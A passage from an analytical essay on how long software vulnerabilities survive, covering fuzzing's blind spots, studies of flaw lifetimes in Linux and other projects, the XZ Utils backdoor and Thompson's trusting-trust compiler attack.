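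A fuzzer can run flawed code many times without triggering the flaw. GitHub gives the example of a web-server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without an error. The function divides by a number that becomes zero only if the visitor sets a certain field to exactly 4,312. Once the fuzzer has reached that line, ordinary coverage measures don't direct it to try other values. Other flaws require larger inputs or longer tests than the fuzzer allows. One in libxml2, a library for reading structured text, requires an input of more than two gigabytes, while the fuzzer afl usually limits inputs to one megabyte.

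Fuzzers are also poor at finding flaws that do not crash the program. If a website lets one customer open another's invoice, the program is running normally, and a fuzzer can't detect the flaw unless somebody has given it the access rules. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, searched 3,915 open-source projects with an automated system that analyzes source code. Only 8% of the 14,090 flaws it reported were of kinds that fuzzers usually catch, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*. The company has not named the projects or published any CVE entries, so outsiders can't check the figure.

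Testers can sometimes add a check for another kind of flaw, but somebody has to think of it first. On 16 December 2021, a week after Log4Shell became public, Google announced improvements to help OSS-Fuzz catch it. Another approach is symbolic execution, which *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes as a systematic way to list a program's interesting paths. It treats the conditions along a path as equations and solves them to get an input that follows it. In principle, it could work out the 4,312 instead of finding it by chance. GitHub also recommends ordinary code review for flaws that fuzzers miss.

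A new fuzz target can expose flaws even in a heavily fuzzed project. In 2024, Google used a language model to write targets for OSS-Fuzz, and one of them exposed a flaw in OpenSSL. The Hacker News (2024) quotes Google as saying that the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that the existing human-written targets could not have found it. Fuzzers also missed an old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that a language model later found.

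### Removing the flaws that attackers would find first

Supporters of fuzzing can reply that defenders don't need to find every flaw. Attackers also find the easy flaws first, and many use the same free tools. If defenders remove those flaws early, attackers have to work much harder to find any.

The example with doubling machines shows how large this benefit can be. An attacker who runs one machine for a month on an untested program finds ten flaws. If the maintainers have already run 32 machines for a month and fixed the 20 flaws they found, the attacker's machine only raises the total search from 32 machine-months to 33, about 4% of a doubling. The attacker should expect to find about 0.09 flaws, or roughly one for every eleven such attempts. Even an attacker with 32 machines would find about two flaws instead of 20.

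Böhme and Falk give a more extreme example. Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker with five million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. This seems too low, since finding five flaws with a hundredfold increase in machines works out to about 0.75 flaws per doubling, which would make the chance at least one in two. But very few attackers could afford millions of machines for a month to find one or two flaws.

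This result is much better for defenders than the one in Anderson's example of a million bugs, where a huge defensive effort hardly reduced the chance of an attack. Anderson assumed that all the bugs were equally hard to find, so attackers and defenders were unlikely to find the same one. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, both sides find the same ones first. That overlap also weakens Rescorla's case against looking for vulnerabilities, because an attacker is quite likely to rediscover an easy flaw.

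The reply is convincing for attackers who search the same way defenders do. It does not apply to someone who reads the code or writes a fuzz target for a part that nobody has tested. Seven years of fuzzing GStreamer did not protect the code that the two targets never reached. An attacker who notices such a gap can start with the easy flaws there.

Maintainers may not notice gaps in OSS-Fuzz's testing. According to GitHub, many developers are not security experts and may feel "protected by Google" once they enroll a project, then forget about it. Some enrolled projects fail to build on Google's machines, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them at all.

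## How long vulnerabilities live: measurements from 2010 to 2026

To learn whether fuzzing or anything else has shortened vulnerability lifetimes, researchers have to identify the change that introduced each flaw. Several have tried since 2010, and their results suggest that a vulnerability in a popular open-source program typically lasts three to five years before someone fixes it.

### Tracing a flaw to its origin

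Most large projects use a version-control system such as git, which stores each change as a dated commit. Developers often put the CVE number in the description of a fix, so the end of a vulnerability's lifetime is easier to date than the beginning. The command git blame can help date the beginning by showing the commit that last changed each line, but that commit may only have moved the faulty line or renamed a variable in it. If the flaw is a missing check, as in Heartbleed, there may be no faulty line to look up, because the fix only adds code.

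Corbet (2010), in *Kernel vulnerabilities*, searched by hand for the origins of about 60 of that year's 80 kernel CVEs before giving up. A Linux kernel developer had told him that most of the flaws then coming to light were very old, and that developers were therefore fixing security problems faster than they were creating them. Of the 55 flaws in Corbet's published table, 22 were already in the code when the kernel's git history began in April 2005, and he could not find the origin of three others. The end date of a vulnerability was also sometimes unclear, since developers had fixed one of the flaws in 2008 but only realised in 2010 that it was a security issue.

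The kernel developer Kees Cook (2016), in *Security bug lifetime*, repeated the exercise for 557 kernel CVEs, using the Ubuntu security team's records of where each flaw came from. The average lifetime was again about five years. The 34 flaws rated "high" severity lasted 6.4 years on average, compared with 5.0 years for the 186 rated "low", so developers had not found the more severe flaws any sooner. These figures are slightly too low because Cook had to date every flaw older than the git history to April 2005.

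In 2017, Frank Li and Vern Paxson automated the search for when a flaw was introduced. They ran git blame on every line that a fix deleted or changed and took the most recent date it returned. This gives a lower bound on the flaw's age, because the flaw may be older than the latest change to those lines. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues tested the method on flaws with known origins and found that its estimates were 347 days too short on average.

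### Lifetimes in eleven projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues wanted an estimate that was right on average, even if it was often wrong about a single flaw. Their method also looks at the lines next to any code that a fix adds, which helps with missing checks. It then averages the dates of all the commits that blame returns, giving more weight to those it returns more often. If blame returns commit i a total of b_i times, and the commit has the date d_i, the estimated date of introduction is

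Σ b_i d_i / Σ b_i.

If three of the relevant lines last changed in January 2010 and a fourth in January 2014, the estimate is January 2011, whereas Li and Paxson's method would give January 2014.

In a check against 1,171 CVEs in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server whose origins others had already traced, the method overestimated the average lifetime of 1,248 days by 117 days. The errors for individual flaws were much larger, with a standard deviation of 933 days, but they mostly cancelled out when averaged. For 100 flaws, the margin of error on the average was about 176 days either way. An earlier method tried to identify the exact commit that introduced each flaw, and its developers had reported 96% accuracy. On the flaws with known origins, it was right only about 40% of the time.

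The full study covered eleven projects written mainly in C or C++. The researchers linked 5,914 of the projects' 11,959 CVEs to a fix and could calculate a lifetime for 5,436 of those.

| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| Qemu | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Wireshark | 1,834 | 1,475 |
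| Apache web server | 1,900 | 1,576 |
| Postgres | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| Tcpdump | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| All CVEs | 1,501 | 1,078 |

The overall mean lifetime is 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years. Chromium and Firefox lower it because they have so many CVEs. If each project counts equally, the mean is 1,943 days, or 5.3 years.

A young project can't contain a 15-year-old flaw, and a project that starts searching its old code will report longer lifetimes, so this table doesn't rank the projects by security. OpenSSL's average is probably high partly because people searched its old code after Heartbleed. Heartbleed itself lasted 828 days, less than a third of that average.

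### The half-life of a vulnerability

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that an exponential curve, like the one that describes radioactive decay, fitted the lifetimes well. Under this curve, the share of vulnerabilities that last longer than t days is

S(t) = e^(−t/1,501).

In an exponential model with a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, half of the flaws are fixed within 1,501 × ln 2 ≈ 1,040 days, or just under three years. About 9% last longer than ten years (3,652 days), since e^(−3,652/1,501) ≈ 0.088. The real data are close to these values, with half of the flaws fixed by day 1,081 and 90% by day 3,520.

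An exponential curve has an unusual property. Among flaws that have already lasted t days, the share that last at least another s days is

e^(−(t+s)/1,501) / e^(−t/1,501) = e^(−s/1,501).

The time already passed, t, cancels out, so a flaw that has been in the code for five years has the same expected time left as a new one, about 4.1 years. Of 1,000 flaws, about 296 would last five years, and about 88 of those would last another five.

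A clean record is still some evidence that a program has no flaws. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing one flaw, and that people would find such a flaw at the rate the curve gives. If they find nothing for five years, the probability that the flaw exists falls to 23%, and after ten years it is 8%. This would be fairly strong support for the claim about assurance, but the calculation assumes that undiscovered flaws are as easy to find as the ones in the study.

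That assumption is doubtful. If some flaws are much harder to find than others, as the fuzzing experiments suggest, people should find the easy ones early, and a flaw that has already gone unfound for five years should, on average, take longer to find from then on than a new flaw. The exponential fit shows no sign of this. Alexopoulos and colleagues took their results to mean that the flaws within a project are about equally hard to find and that people find them in random order. But the hardest flaws may be missing from the data because nobody has found them yet. Tools have also improved, which could have made old flaws easier to find in later years and hidden differences in how hard flaws are to find.

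The curve fits the data very well up to about 4,200 days and reasonably well up to about 5,000 (nearly 14 years), a range that covers 98% of the data. Beyond that it fails. It overestimates the number of flaws older than 6,000 days, which is expected because many of the projects have little code that old. It is therefore unsuitable for estimating how many flaws, like Shellshock, last 20 or 25 years.

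### Why the flaws are getting older

Across all eleven projects, the average lifetime of the flaws fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year. The increase was clear in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server. Four other projects showed an increase but had less data, and the remaining four, including Firefox, had no particular trend.

The optimistic explanation, which Corbet heard in 2010, is that programmers are introducing fewer new flaws while others work through the old ones, so the flaws that remain to be fixed are older on average. The pessimistic explanation is that programmers introduce flaws as fast as ever, and the flaws people find are older simply because the code is older.

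Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the pessimistic explanation more likely. They argued that if new flaws had become rare, the distribution of lifetimes would have changed shape, with relatively few short lifetimes. Instead it stayed exponential while its mean rose. This is reasonable evidence against a sharp drop in new flaws, but it can't rule out a small one, because an exponential distribution with a higher mean also has a smaller share of short lifetimes. If the mean rises from 1,300 to 1,700 days, for example, the share of flaws fixed within a year falls from about 24% to 19%.

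They also found some grounds for optimism when they compared the age of the vulnerabilities with the age of the surrounding code. For each year, they took each project's code on 1 July and worked out how long ago each line had last changed. The average vulnerability was younger than the average line of code in Linux, Chromium, Firefox and the Apache web server, and in Chromium the gap was widening. They suggested that parts of the code were maturing, so that people no longer found vulnerabilities there, and that a project might eventually reach a point where code older than a certain age was mostly free of them.

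They considered the obvious objection that perhaps nobody is looking for flaws in the oldest code. They replied that they did not believe people searched old and very old code very differently. However, they had no measurements of this, and elsewhere in the paper they wrote that security researchers tend to concentrate on new, less tested code. OpenSSL is a reason not to rely on their reply, because its old code seemed fairly clean until people searched it after Heartbleed. The evidence for maturity is therefore suggestive at best, and it would be more convincing if researchers also knew how much effort went into searching code of each age.

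### Flaw types and fuzzing

Alexopoulos and colleagues sorted the CVEs into six broad categories and found no statistically significant difference in lifetime between them within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Across all projects, the categories' mean lifetimes ranged from 1,346 to 1,761 days, but this difference arose because projects with long lifetimes also had more flaws of certain kinds. General coding errors such as infinite loops, for instance, had the longest mean lifetime overall but the shortest in Firefox. The result counts against the idea that memory errors, say, are generally harder to find than missing input checks, although categories this broad could hide differences between narrower types of flaw.

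Between 2011 and 2020, the lifetimes of memory errors in Linux followed much the same trend as those of other flaws, even though syzkaller, a fuzzer for the kernel, was released during that period. The researchers found no sign of the rise and fall that fuzzing should have caused in the lifetimes of memory errors in particular. A newly adopted fuzzer should uncover many old flaws, which raises the average lifetime, and later catch new flaws soon after they enter the code, which lowers it.

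One reason may be that fuzzing a large system is never finished. Four of the five longest-lived flaws with known origins were in Linux. Each was about 5,000 days old, and syzkaller had found two of them in USB drivers. A researcher reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team found more with a new USB fuzzer in 2020. If new fuzzing methods keep uncovering old flaws, the initial rise in lifetimes can last for many years.

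Average CVE lifetimes are also badly suited to detecting any benefit from fuzzing. By the time of the study, developers had fixed more than 3,000 kernel bugs found by syzkaller, but most never received a CVE, sometimes because the fix came before the next release. Successful fuzzing could raise the average, because it omits flaws that a fuzzer removes within days but includes a 13-year-old flaw that the fuzzer finds. The missing effect is therefore only weak evidence that fuzzing fails to shorten lifetimes.

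### Ordinary kernel bugs

A much larger study seems to show that people find kernel flaws far sooner. Kernel developers often add a line beginning "Fixes:" to a bug fix to identify the commit that introduced the bug. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used these lines to collect 125,183 pairs of bug-introducing and bug-fixing commits from 2005 to January 2026. The bugs had a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years.

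| Study | What it counted | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 557 kernel CVEs | About 5 years | Not given |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Kernel CVEs linked to a fix | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Qu | 125,183 kernel bugs of all kinds | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |

Most of the difference comes from what the studies counted. Only 158 of Qu's records carry a CVE number. The rest include many ordinary bugs, which break something that a user or developer soon notices. In her follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026), about 30% of the fixes came from the person who had introduced the bug. Those fixes took an average of 0.88 years, compared with 2.59 years for fixes by other people. Authors may fix their own bugs faster because they know the code better, as Qu suggested, but they are also likely to be the first to hear about a bug that shows up quickly.

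Bugs without an obvious symptom have lifetimes much closer to those of the CVEs. Race conditions, for example, cause errors only when two operations overlap in a particular way, which may happen once in a million runs. In Qu's data they lasted 5.1 years on average, longer than any other type she measured. Alexopoulos and colleagues' figure for a similar category of kernel CVEs was 5.2 years. Qu identified types from keywords in the descriptions of fixes and left more than half of the bugs unclassified, so her averages by type are rough.

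The older bugs in her data also resemble CVEs. Of all the bugs, 13.5% lasted at least five years and 4.2% lasted at least ten, so 31% of those that reached five years lasted another five. The exponential fit for CVEs gives 30%. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes sense if the kernel has many bugs with symptoms, which people find within months, and fewer without symptoms, which they find slowly. In that case, the claims about diagnosis and discovery would mostly describe different bugs.

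One of the oldest bugs lasted 19 years. A developer introduced it in August 2006 while fixing another problem in the kernel's network filter, and it made the kernel lose track of whether it could release some memory. The bug was hard to trigger, and the developer who eventually fixed it had to run a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to reproduce it.

### The rise from 0% to 69%

Qu also grouped the bugs by the year in which they entered the code, and the results seem to show enormous progress.

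| Year introduced | Found within a year | Mean lifetime (years) | Number of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 9.9 | 1,033 |
| 2014 | 31% | 3.9 | 3,991 |
| 2018 | 54% | 1.7 | 11,334 |
| 2022 | 69% | 0.8 | 11,090 |

She pointed out that the mean lifetimes are misleading, because a bug introduced in 2022 can't yet have lasted ten years. She considered the share of bugs found within a year a fairer comparison. She called the rise in that share real progress, probably due to syzkaller, better analysis tools and more reviewers.

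The figure of 0% for 2010 is hard to believe. Developers fixed some new kernel bugs quickly at the time, and Corbet's table includes a vulnerability that was gone within months, two releases after it entered the code. More likely, few developers were using the "Fixes:" line in 2010 and 2011. The data would then omit bugs introduced and fixed in 2010 but include those that survived until the line was common. This would also explain why there are so few bugs from 2010 and why their mean lifetime is twice that of the kernel CVEs. Even over the whole period, only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix include the line.

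The 69% for 2022 is probably too high for a different reason. By January 2026, bugs introduced in 2022 had been in the code for about three and a half years on average, and the total leaves out those that nobody had found by then. The exponential curve for CVEs gives a sense of how much this matters. It implies that people find 22% of all flaws within a year, but that this share rises to 38% when only flaws found within three and a half years are counted. The percentage would therefore rise for recent years even if nobody had become faster at finding bugs. This could account for much of the increase between 2018 and 2022, when the "Fixes:" line was presumably already common.

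Kernel developers may still have improved. Fuzzers and automatic checks now run on the kernel continuously and have probably helped. But the rise from 0% to 69% greatly exaggerates any improvement, and the data can't show how much of the rise is real.

### Survival analysis

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends before all the patients have died. They use survival analysis, which counts the surviving patients for as long as they were observed. Suppose that 100 flaws are known and developers fix ten in the first month. Ten more then drop out of the study, and developers fix five of the remaining 80 in the second month. The estimated share still unfixed after two months is 90/100 × 75/80, or 84%.

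*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) applied this approach to 22,700 CVEs in 9,800 projects. It counted a vulnerability's "lifetime" from when the CVE became public or a developer first mentioned it in a commit. The median of 34 days therefore measures repair time and leaves out the time the flaw was hidden. The study also excluded repairs that took more than a year.

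A typical repair took about a month, while the typical vulnerability in the eleven-project study had been in the code for about three years. The projects and flaws differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it agrees with Stenberg's experience at curl. Having more contributors did not seem to speed up repairs. The median repair time was 68 days in projects with more than 1,000 contributors, compared with 24 to 28 days in smaller ones. The relationship was weak, and large projects may have more complicated code, but one would expect them to make repairs faster if having more contributors made every fix obvious sooner.

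*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,464 CVEs issued by the kernel project since it began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its fix, including the time before discovery, was 1,976 days, or 5.4 years. More than 89% of the fixes came over a year after the flaw was introduced. As in Cook's data, severe flaws did not have shorter lifetimes; the median was 2,115 days for flaws rated "critical" and 1,562 for those rated "low". This is probably because developers can't prioritize a flaw they don't know about, and most of each lifetime probably passed before the flaw was discovered.

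The 5.4-year figure probably overestimates the lifetime of a typical kernel CVE. The kernel project maintains several long-term versions, and the study counted a CVE separately for each version it affected, which produced 32,857 cases. A flaw from 2015 could appear in all six versions studied, while a recent flaw might appear in only one, so old flaws carried extra weight. The study also did not include bugs that developers caught before a release, while Qu's data does.

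The median was 1,112 days in the newest of the six versions and 2,677 in the oldest. The researchers concluded that developers fix newer kernels sooner and advised users to upgrade. That may be good advice, but part of the difference comes from the age of the versions. After a long-term version comes out, developers mainly add fixes to it, so most flaws in an old version must have entered the code before its release, and those fixed today will have long recorded lifetimes.

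They also examined why it is often unclear when a flaw was introduced. Half of the fixes added four lines or fewer, but the commits that introduced the flaws could be huge. One added a file system of more than 24,000 lines. Developers often combine months of work into a single commit before it enters the kernel, so the kernel's history often doesn't show when the mistake was made or which reviewers had a chance to see it.

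### Flaws that nobody has found

All of these studies count only vulnerabilities that somebody found. Survival analysis can account for known flaws that are still unfixed, but not for undiscovered ones. Leaving out undiscovered flaws can make the average lifetime look far too short.

Suppose that 100 flaws enter a program on the same day. On average, fifty easy ones take two years to find and fifty hard ones take 50 years. After ten years, people will have found nearly all of the easy flaws and about nine of the hard ones. A researcher who averages the lifetimes of these 59 flaws will get 2.4 years. The average for all 100, including the 41 still in the code, is 26 years.

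The real proportions could be better or worse, and nobody can infer them from the ages of known flaws. A reader, martinfick (2010), made this objection to Corbet in the discussion of *Kernel vulnerabilities*, writing that old flaws among the year's discoveries might mean that developers were introducing fewer new ones, or only that they were bad at finding the new ones. Corbet's table listed dozens of fixes since version 2.6.33 and no new vulnerabilities, but he did not believe for a moment that developers had stopped making mistakes. He expected many of the latest mistakes to take five years or more to find.

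Programmers sometimes remove an undiscovered flaw without noticing. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a kernel flaw that entered the code in 2015 and disappeared about a year later when someone tidied up the surrounding code. People recognised it as a vulnerability only after it came back six months later. If it had not come back, it would probably never have received a CVE, and nobody knows how many flaws are removed this way.

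In comments on *Kernel vulnerabilities*, two of Corbet's readers suggested ways to learn more. ballombe (2010) proposed choosing one old version of the kernel and recording when people reported each flaw that affected it. Ozment and Schechter had done this for OpenBSD, though the method misses flaws that nobody reports. bfields proposed looking only at the flaws that a new search method finds. If older methods would have missed nearly all of them, those flaws might be close to a random sample of the ones still in the code. The sample would not be truly random, because any new method misses some kinds of flaws, but it would include flaws that years of reading, testing and fuzzing had left behind. Language models later found such flaws, including vulnerabilities more than two decades old.

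## The XZ Utils backdoor, 2021 to 2024: a flaw placed to escape review

As far as anyone knows, nearly all the flaws in these studies were accidents. But someone who plants a backdoor chooses where to put it and can take into account who will review the code. In March 2024, a developer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing files. It would have let whoever planted it run commands on affected servers that accepted remote logins through SSH.

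Few people had heard of XZ Utils, but Schneier wrote in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) that it was on hundreds of millions of computers. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small, harmless patch. Tan sent more patches and soon began reviewing other people's changes. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes Tan's reviews as reasonably good, even when the changes were complicated.

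The programmer Russ Cox collected the project's emails and code changes in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In spring 2022, two strangers calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining that Collin was too slow. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until XZ had a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". He added that Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work, and by the end of June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, so whoever was behind Tan probably invented the complainers too.

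By the end of 2022, Tan could add changes to the code directly, and by March 2023 Tan was building the project's releases. Most of Tan's work was genuine. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects. Przymus and Durieux report only eight malicious changes to XZ, all from 2024. Tan's largest contributions were to documentation and translations, which take less effort than code and attract less scrutiny.

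Many people blamed the attack on Collin's lack of support. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, objected that paid and unstressed maintainers also welcome help from strangers. This seems right. Money helped OpenSSL after Heartbleed because the project had too few people looking for mistakes, but a better-funded XZ might still have accepted a skilled volunteer who had done two years of good work.

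### What the public source did not show

XZ published its code in a repository and in release archives. The repository records every change and is where reviewers normally look. Linux distributions such as Debian download a release archive and build it into a working program. Release archives usually contain extra files that make building easier, so a difference between the archive and the repository is not suspicious in itself.

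On 23 February 2024, Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the repository, inside what looked like test data. A compression program has to cope with damaged files, so its developers keep some for testing, and nobody can read such a file the way they read code. Long before Tan arrived, XZ's documentation already stated that developers had made many of these files by hand and that no easier-to-read version existed.

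The rest of the backdoor was an altered build instruction, which Tan put only in the archive for version 5.6.0, published the next day. When a distribution built XZ from that archive, the instruction extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to the finished library. Collin, writing under his username, explained in *xz backdoor* that the test files did nothing without the instruction. Someone could therefore have read every line of source code in the repository without seeing the backdoor.

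Reading the SSH server's code wouldn't have helped either, because OpenSSH does not use XZ. But Debian, Red Hat and some other distributors modify OpenSSH to notify systemd, the program that manages a computer's services, when the server has started. Systemd's library used XZ's library, so the SSH server loaded both. As with Shellshock, the danger came from combining programs that were harmless separately, but this time an attacker noticed the combination first and added a backdoor to XZ.

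There were a few visible signs. No test in version 5.6.0 used the new test files. On 28 February, Tan also changed XZ's check for Landlock, a Linux security feature, and introduced a tiny typo that made XZ always treat Landlock as unavailable. The records list Collin as the committer, so he probably missed the error, although Cox notes that Tan could have forged his name. Apparently nobody else objected in the following month. The missed error is better evidence against the claim about discovery than the hidden files are, because anyone reading the repository could have spotted it.

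Tan had also weakened one of the automatic checks. In March 2023, Tan became the contact for bugs that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in XZ. In July, Tan turned off a feature that the backdoor later relied on, but only for fuzzing. Tan said the feature conflicted with Address Sanitizer, which may have been true.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, who worked on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, explained in a comment on *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that he had been running small speed tests and wanted the computer to be otherwise idle. He noticed that the SSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though logins were failing immediately because of wrong usernames. A profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, showed that the time was being spent in XZ's library, but not in which function. Freund then remembered that the memory checker Valgrind had reported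 something odd in his automated tests a few weeks earlier, after a software update. He wrote that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences."

A failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it, according to *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Freund first suspected Debian's own package, then found that XZ's release archives contained an instruction missing from the repository. He privately told Debian and other distributors on 28 March and published a warning the next day, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0.

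By then the backdoor had reached Debian's unstable and testing versions, the beta of Fedora 40, Fedora's development version and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives new software continuously. Most of these are for people testing software before its wider release. Schneier thought the backdoor would have reached the main versions of Debian and Red Hat within a few weeks if it had not been found. In the days before the discovery, Tan and another unknown contributor, "Hans Jansen", were still asking Ubuntu and Debian to adopt the latest release. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

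### Strength or luck

People have read the episode as proof of both open source's strength and its weakness. LWN thought both readings could be right, because the discovery took enormous luck but also skilled developers who were free to investigate anything that behaved strangely.

Once Freund had found the cause, the response was fast. Debian withdrew the affected version the same day. Florian Weimer, who had written the better fix for Shellshock, was the first to isolate the injected code. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who became active in the project after the disclosure, compared with 19 developers in the weeks before it. One LWN reader, farnz (2024), had always read the many-eyes claim as the claim about diagnosis, and thought XZ fitted it. XZ does fit that reading, although Collin needed until 29 May to check almost three years of changes and publish a clean release.

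The evidence for the claim about discovery is much weaker. Another reader, barryascott (2024), pointed out in *open source and code review* that code review had not found the flaw. Somebody replied that Freund could satisfy his curiosity because he had full access to the source. Both are right, but Freund's first clues came from a profiler and a memory checker, which also work on closed programs. Openness mattered afterwards, because it let him compare the archive with the repository and show where the backdoor came from.

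He also had a symptom to trace only because the backdoor was slow. Each time the SSH server started a process, the backdoor searched the computer's memory for the functions it needed, and a faster search might have gone unnoticed.

Even the diagnosis nearly failed. On 4 March, people using Red Hat's distributions began to see Valgrind errors caused by the backdoor. In Raymond's account of debugging, such reports go to the maintainers, but one of XZ's maintainers was now the attacker. On 8 March, Tan published a false fix, and the next day replaced the test files with ones that stopped the errors, saying the change would make the files easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day, and nobody traced the errors to their real cause for almost three weeks. Raymond's process works only if the people who receive the reports are honest. Freund understood this and chose not to report the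 problem to XZ.

In 2000, Raymond predicted that a backdoor in the Apache web server would probably be detected within four days. The XZ backdoor lasted 34 days, more than eight times as long, though XZ had far fewer readers than Apache. That is still much shorter than the three years or so that a typical vulnerability lasts. Both comparisons are weak evidence about backdoors in general, because nobody can count the ones that are still hidden. In April 2024, two open-source foundations warned that strangers had also tried to gain control of JavaScript projects in a similar way.

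### Thompson's compiler

Forty years earlier, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described a backdoor that leaves even less for a reader to find. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award for computer science, Thompson (1984) considered the compiler, which turns source code into a form the machine can run.

Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles Unix's login program, it adds a second password known only to the attacker. The login program's source is clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the alteration. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and use an existing copy to build the next one, so Thompson added a second alteration that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations again. After compiling this version once, he could delete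 the alterations from the source. Every compiler built with the altered copy would still contain them and would still add the extra password to the login program, with "no trace in source anywhere".

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. XZ shows how hard this is, because Collin had reason to trust Tan, who had done more than two years of useful work.

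The XZ backdoor was less extreme than Thompson's, since all of its parts were in public files. But anyone who relied on reading the source made the mistake he described, by assuming that the program on their computer came only from that source.

David Wheeler's doctoral dissertation later described a way to use source code to detect Thompson's attack. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and builds are repeatable, the final output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. The test would miss a backdoor present in both compilers, but an attacker would have to alter two unrelated programs in advance.

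### When the author chooses the place

If n readers each independently have a chance p of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Nobody chooses p for an accidental flaw, which ends up wherever a programmer made a mistake, but an attacker can look for the place where p is lowest.

Suppose a program has 100 places where a flaw could be. In 99 of them, each reader has a 1 in 100 chance of noticing it. In the last, perhaps a binary test file, the chance is 1 in 100,000. An accidental flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places, but an attacker always chooses the last one.

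| People who read the code | Chance of finding an accidental flaw | Chance of finding the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 10% |

A project with a thousand readers would catch nearly every accidental bug but almost no backdoors, so its good record with ordinary bugs does not show that nobody has planted anything in it. The project would need about 69,000 readers for an even chance of finding the backdoor. If it stopped using binary test files, the attacker would have to hide the flaw where each reader has a 1% chance of finding it, and the same thousand readers would almost certainly catch it.

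In this example, removing a hiding place helps far more than adding readers. Real projects have many hiding places, and in LWN's view the attacker would have found another route if this one had been closed. Still, simplification can help even when nobody suspects an attack. On 29 February 2024, a programmer who was trimming systemd's dependencies proposed that its library stop loading the XZ library. The developers accepted the change on 5 March, which would have blocked the backdoor in later versions of systemd. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, speculated that the change made the attacker hurry.

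An attacker can also choose a project with a small n. Przymus and Durieux thought XZ was an attractive target partly because it had a single maintainer and only about ten active people in its chat channel. An attacker can also change p after placing the flaw. Tan could redirect fuzzing reports and explain away errors, which nobody was doing for Heartbleed.

Anderson's symmetric model also doesn't fit deliberate flaws, because it assumes that attackers have to search for flaws just as defenders do. Tan already knew where the backdoor was. It worked only for someone with a particular secret key, so other attackers could not have used it even after reading Freund's warning. Rescorla's worry about announcing flaws therefore hardly applies here.

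Some changes after the attack made it harder to hide code between the source and the finished program. Arch Linux began building XZ directly from the repository, which leaves out anything that exists only in a release archive. Raymond wrote autodafe, a tool that helps projects replace complicated build scripts like those Tan had altered.

Reviewers can also examine the compiled program. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the compiled XZ library from version 5.6.0 with an earlier version and correctly classified the changes as malicious. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, classified them as benign when it worked from its own summaries. The backdoor had been well known for more than a year by then, so GPT-5 may have recognised it from its training data.

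## Language models read old code, 2024 to 2026

GPT-5 may have recognised the XZ backdoor from its training data, but no language model can have memorised a flaw that nobody had described. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to look for undiscovered vulnerabilities in programs that people had reviewed for years or decades. If going that long without a discovered flaw were good evidence that a program is safe, the models should have found very few.

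### The first finds

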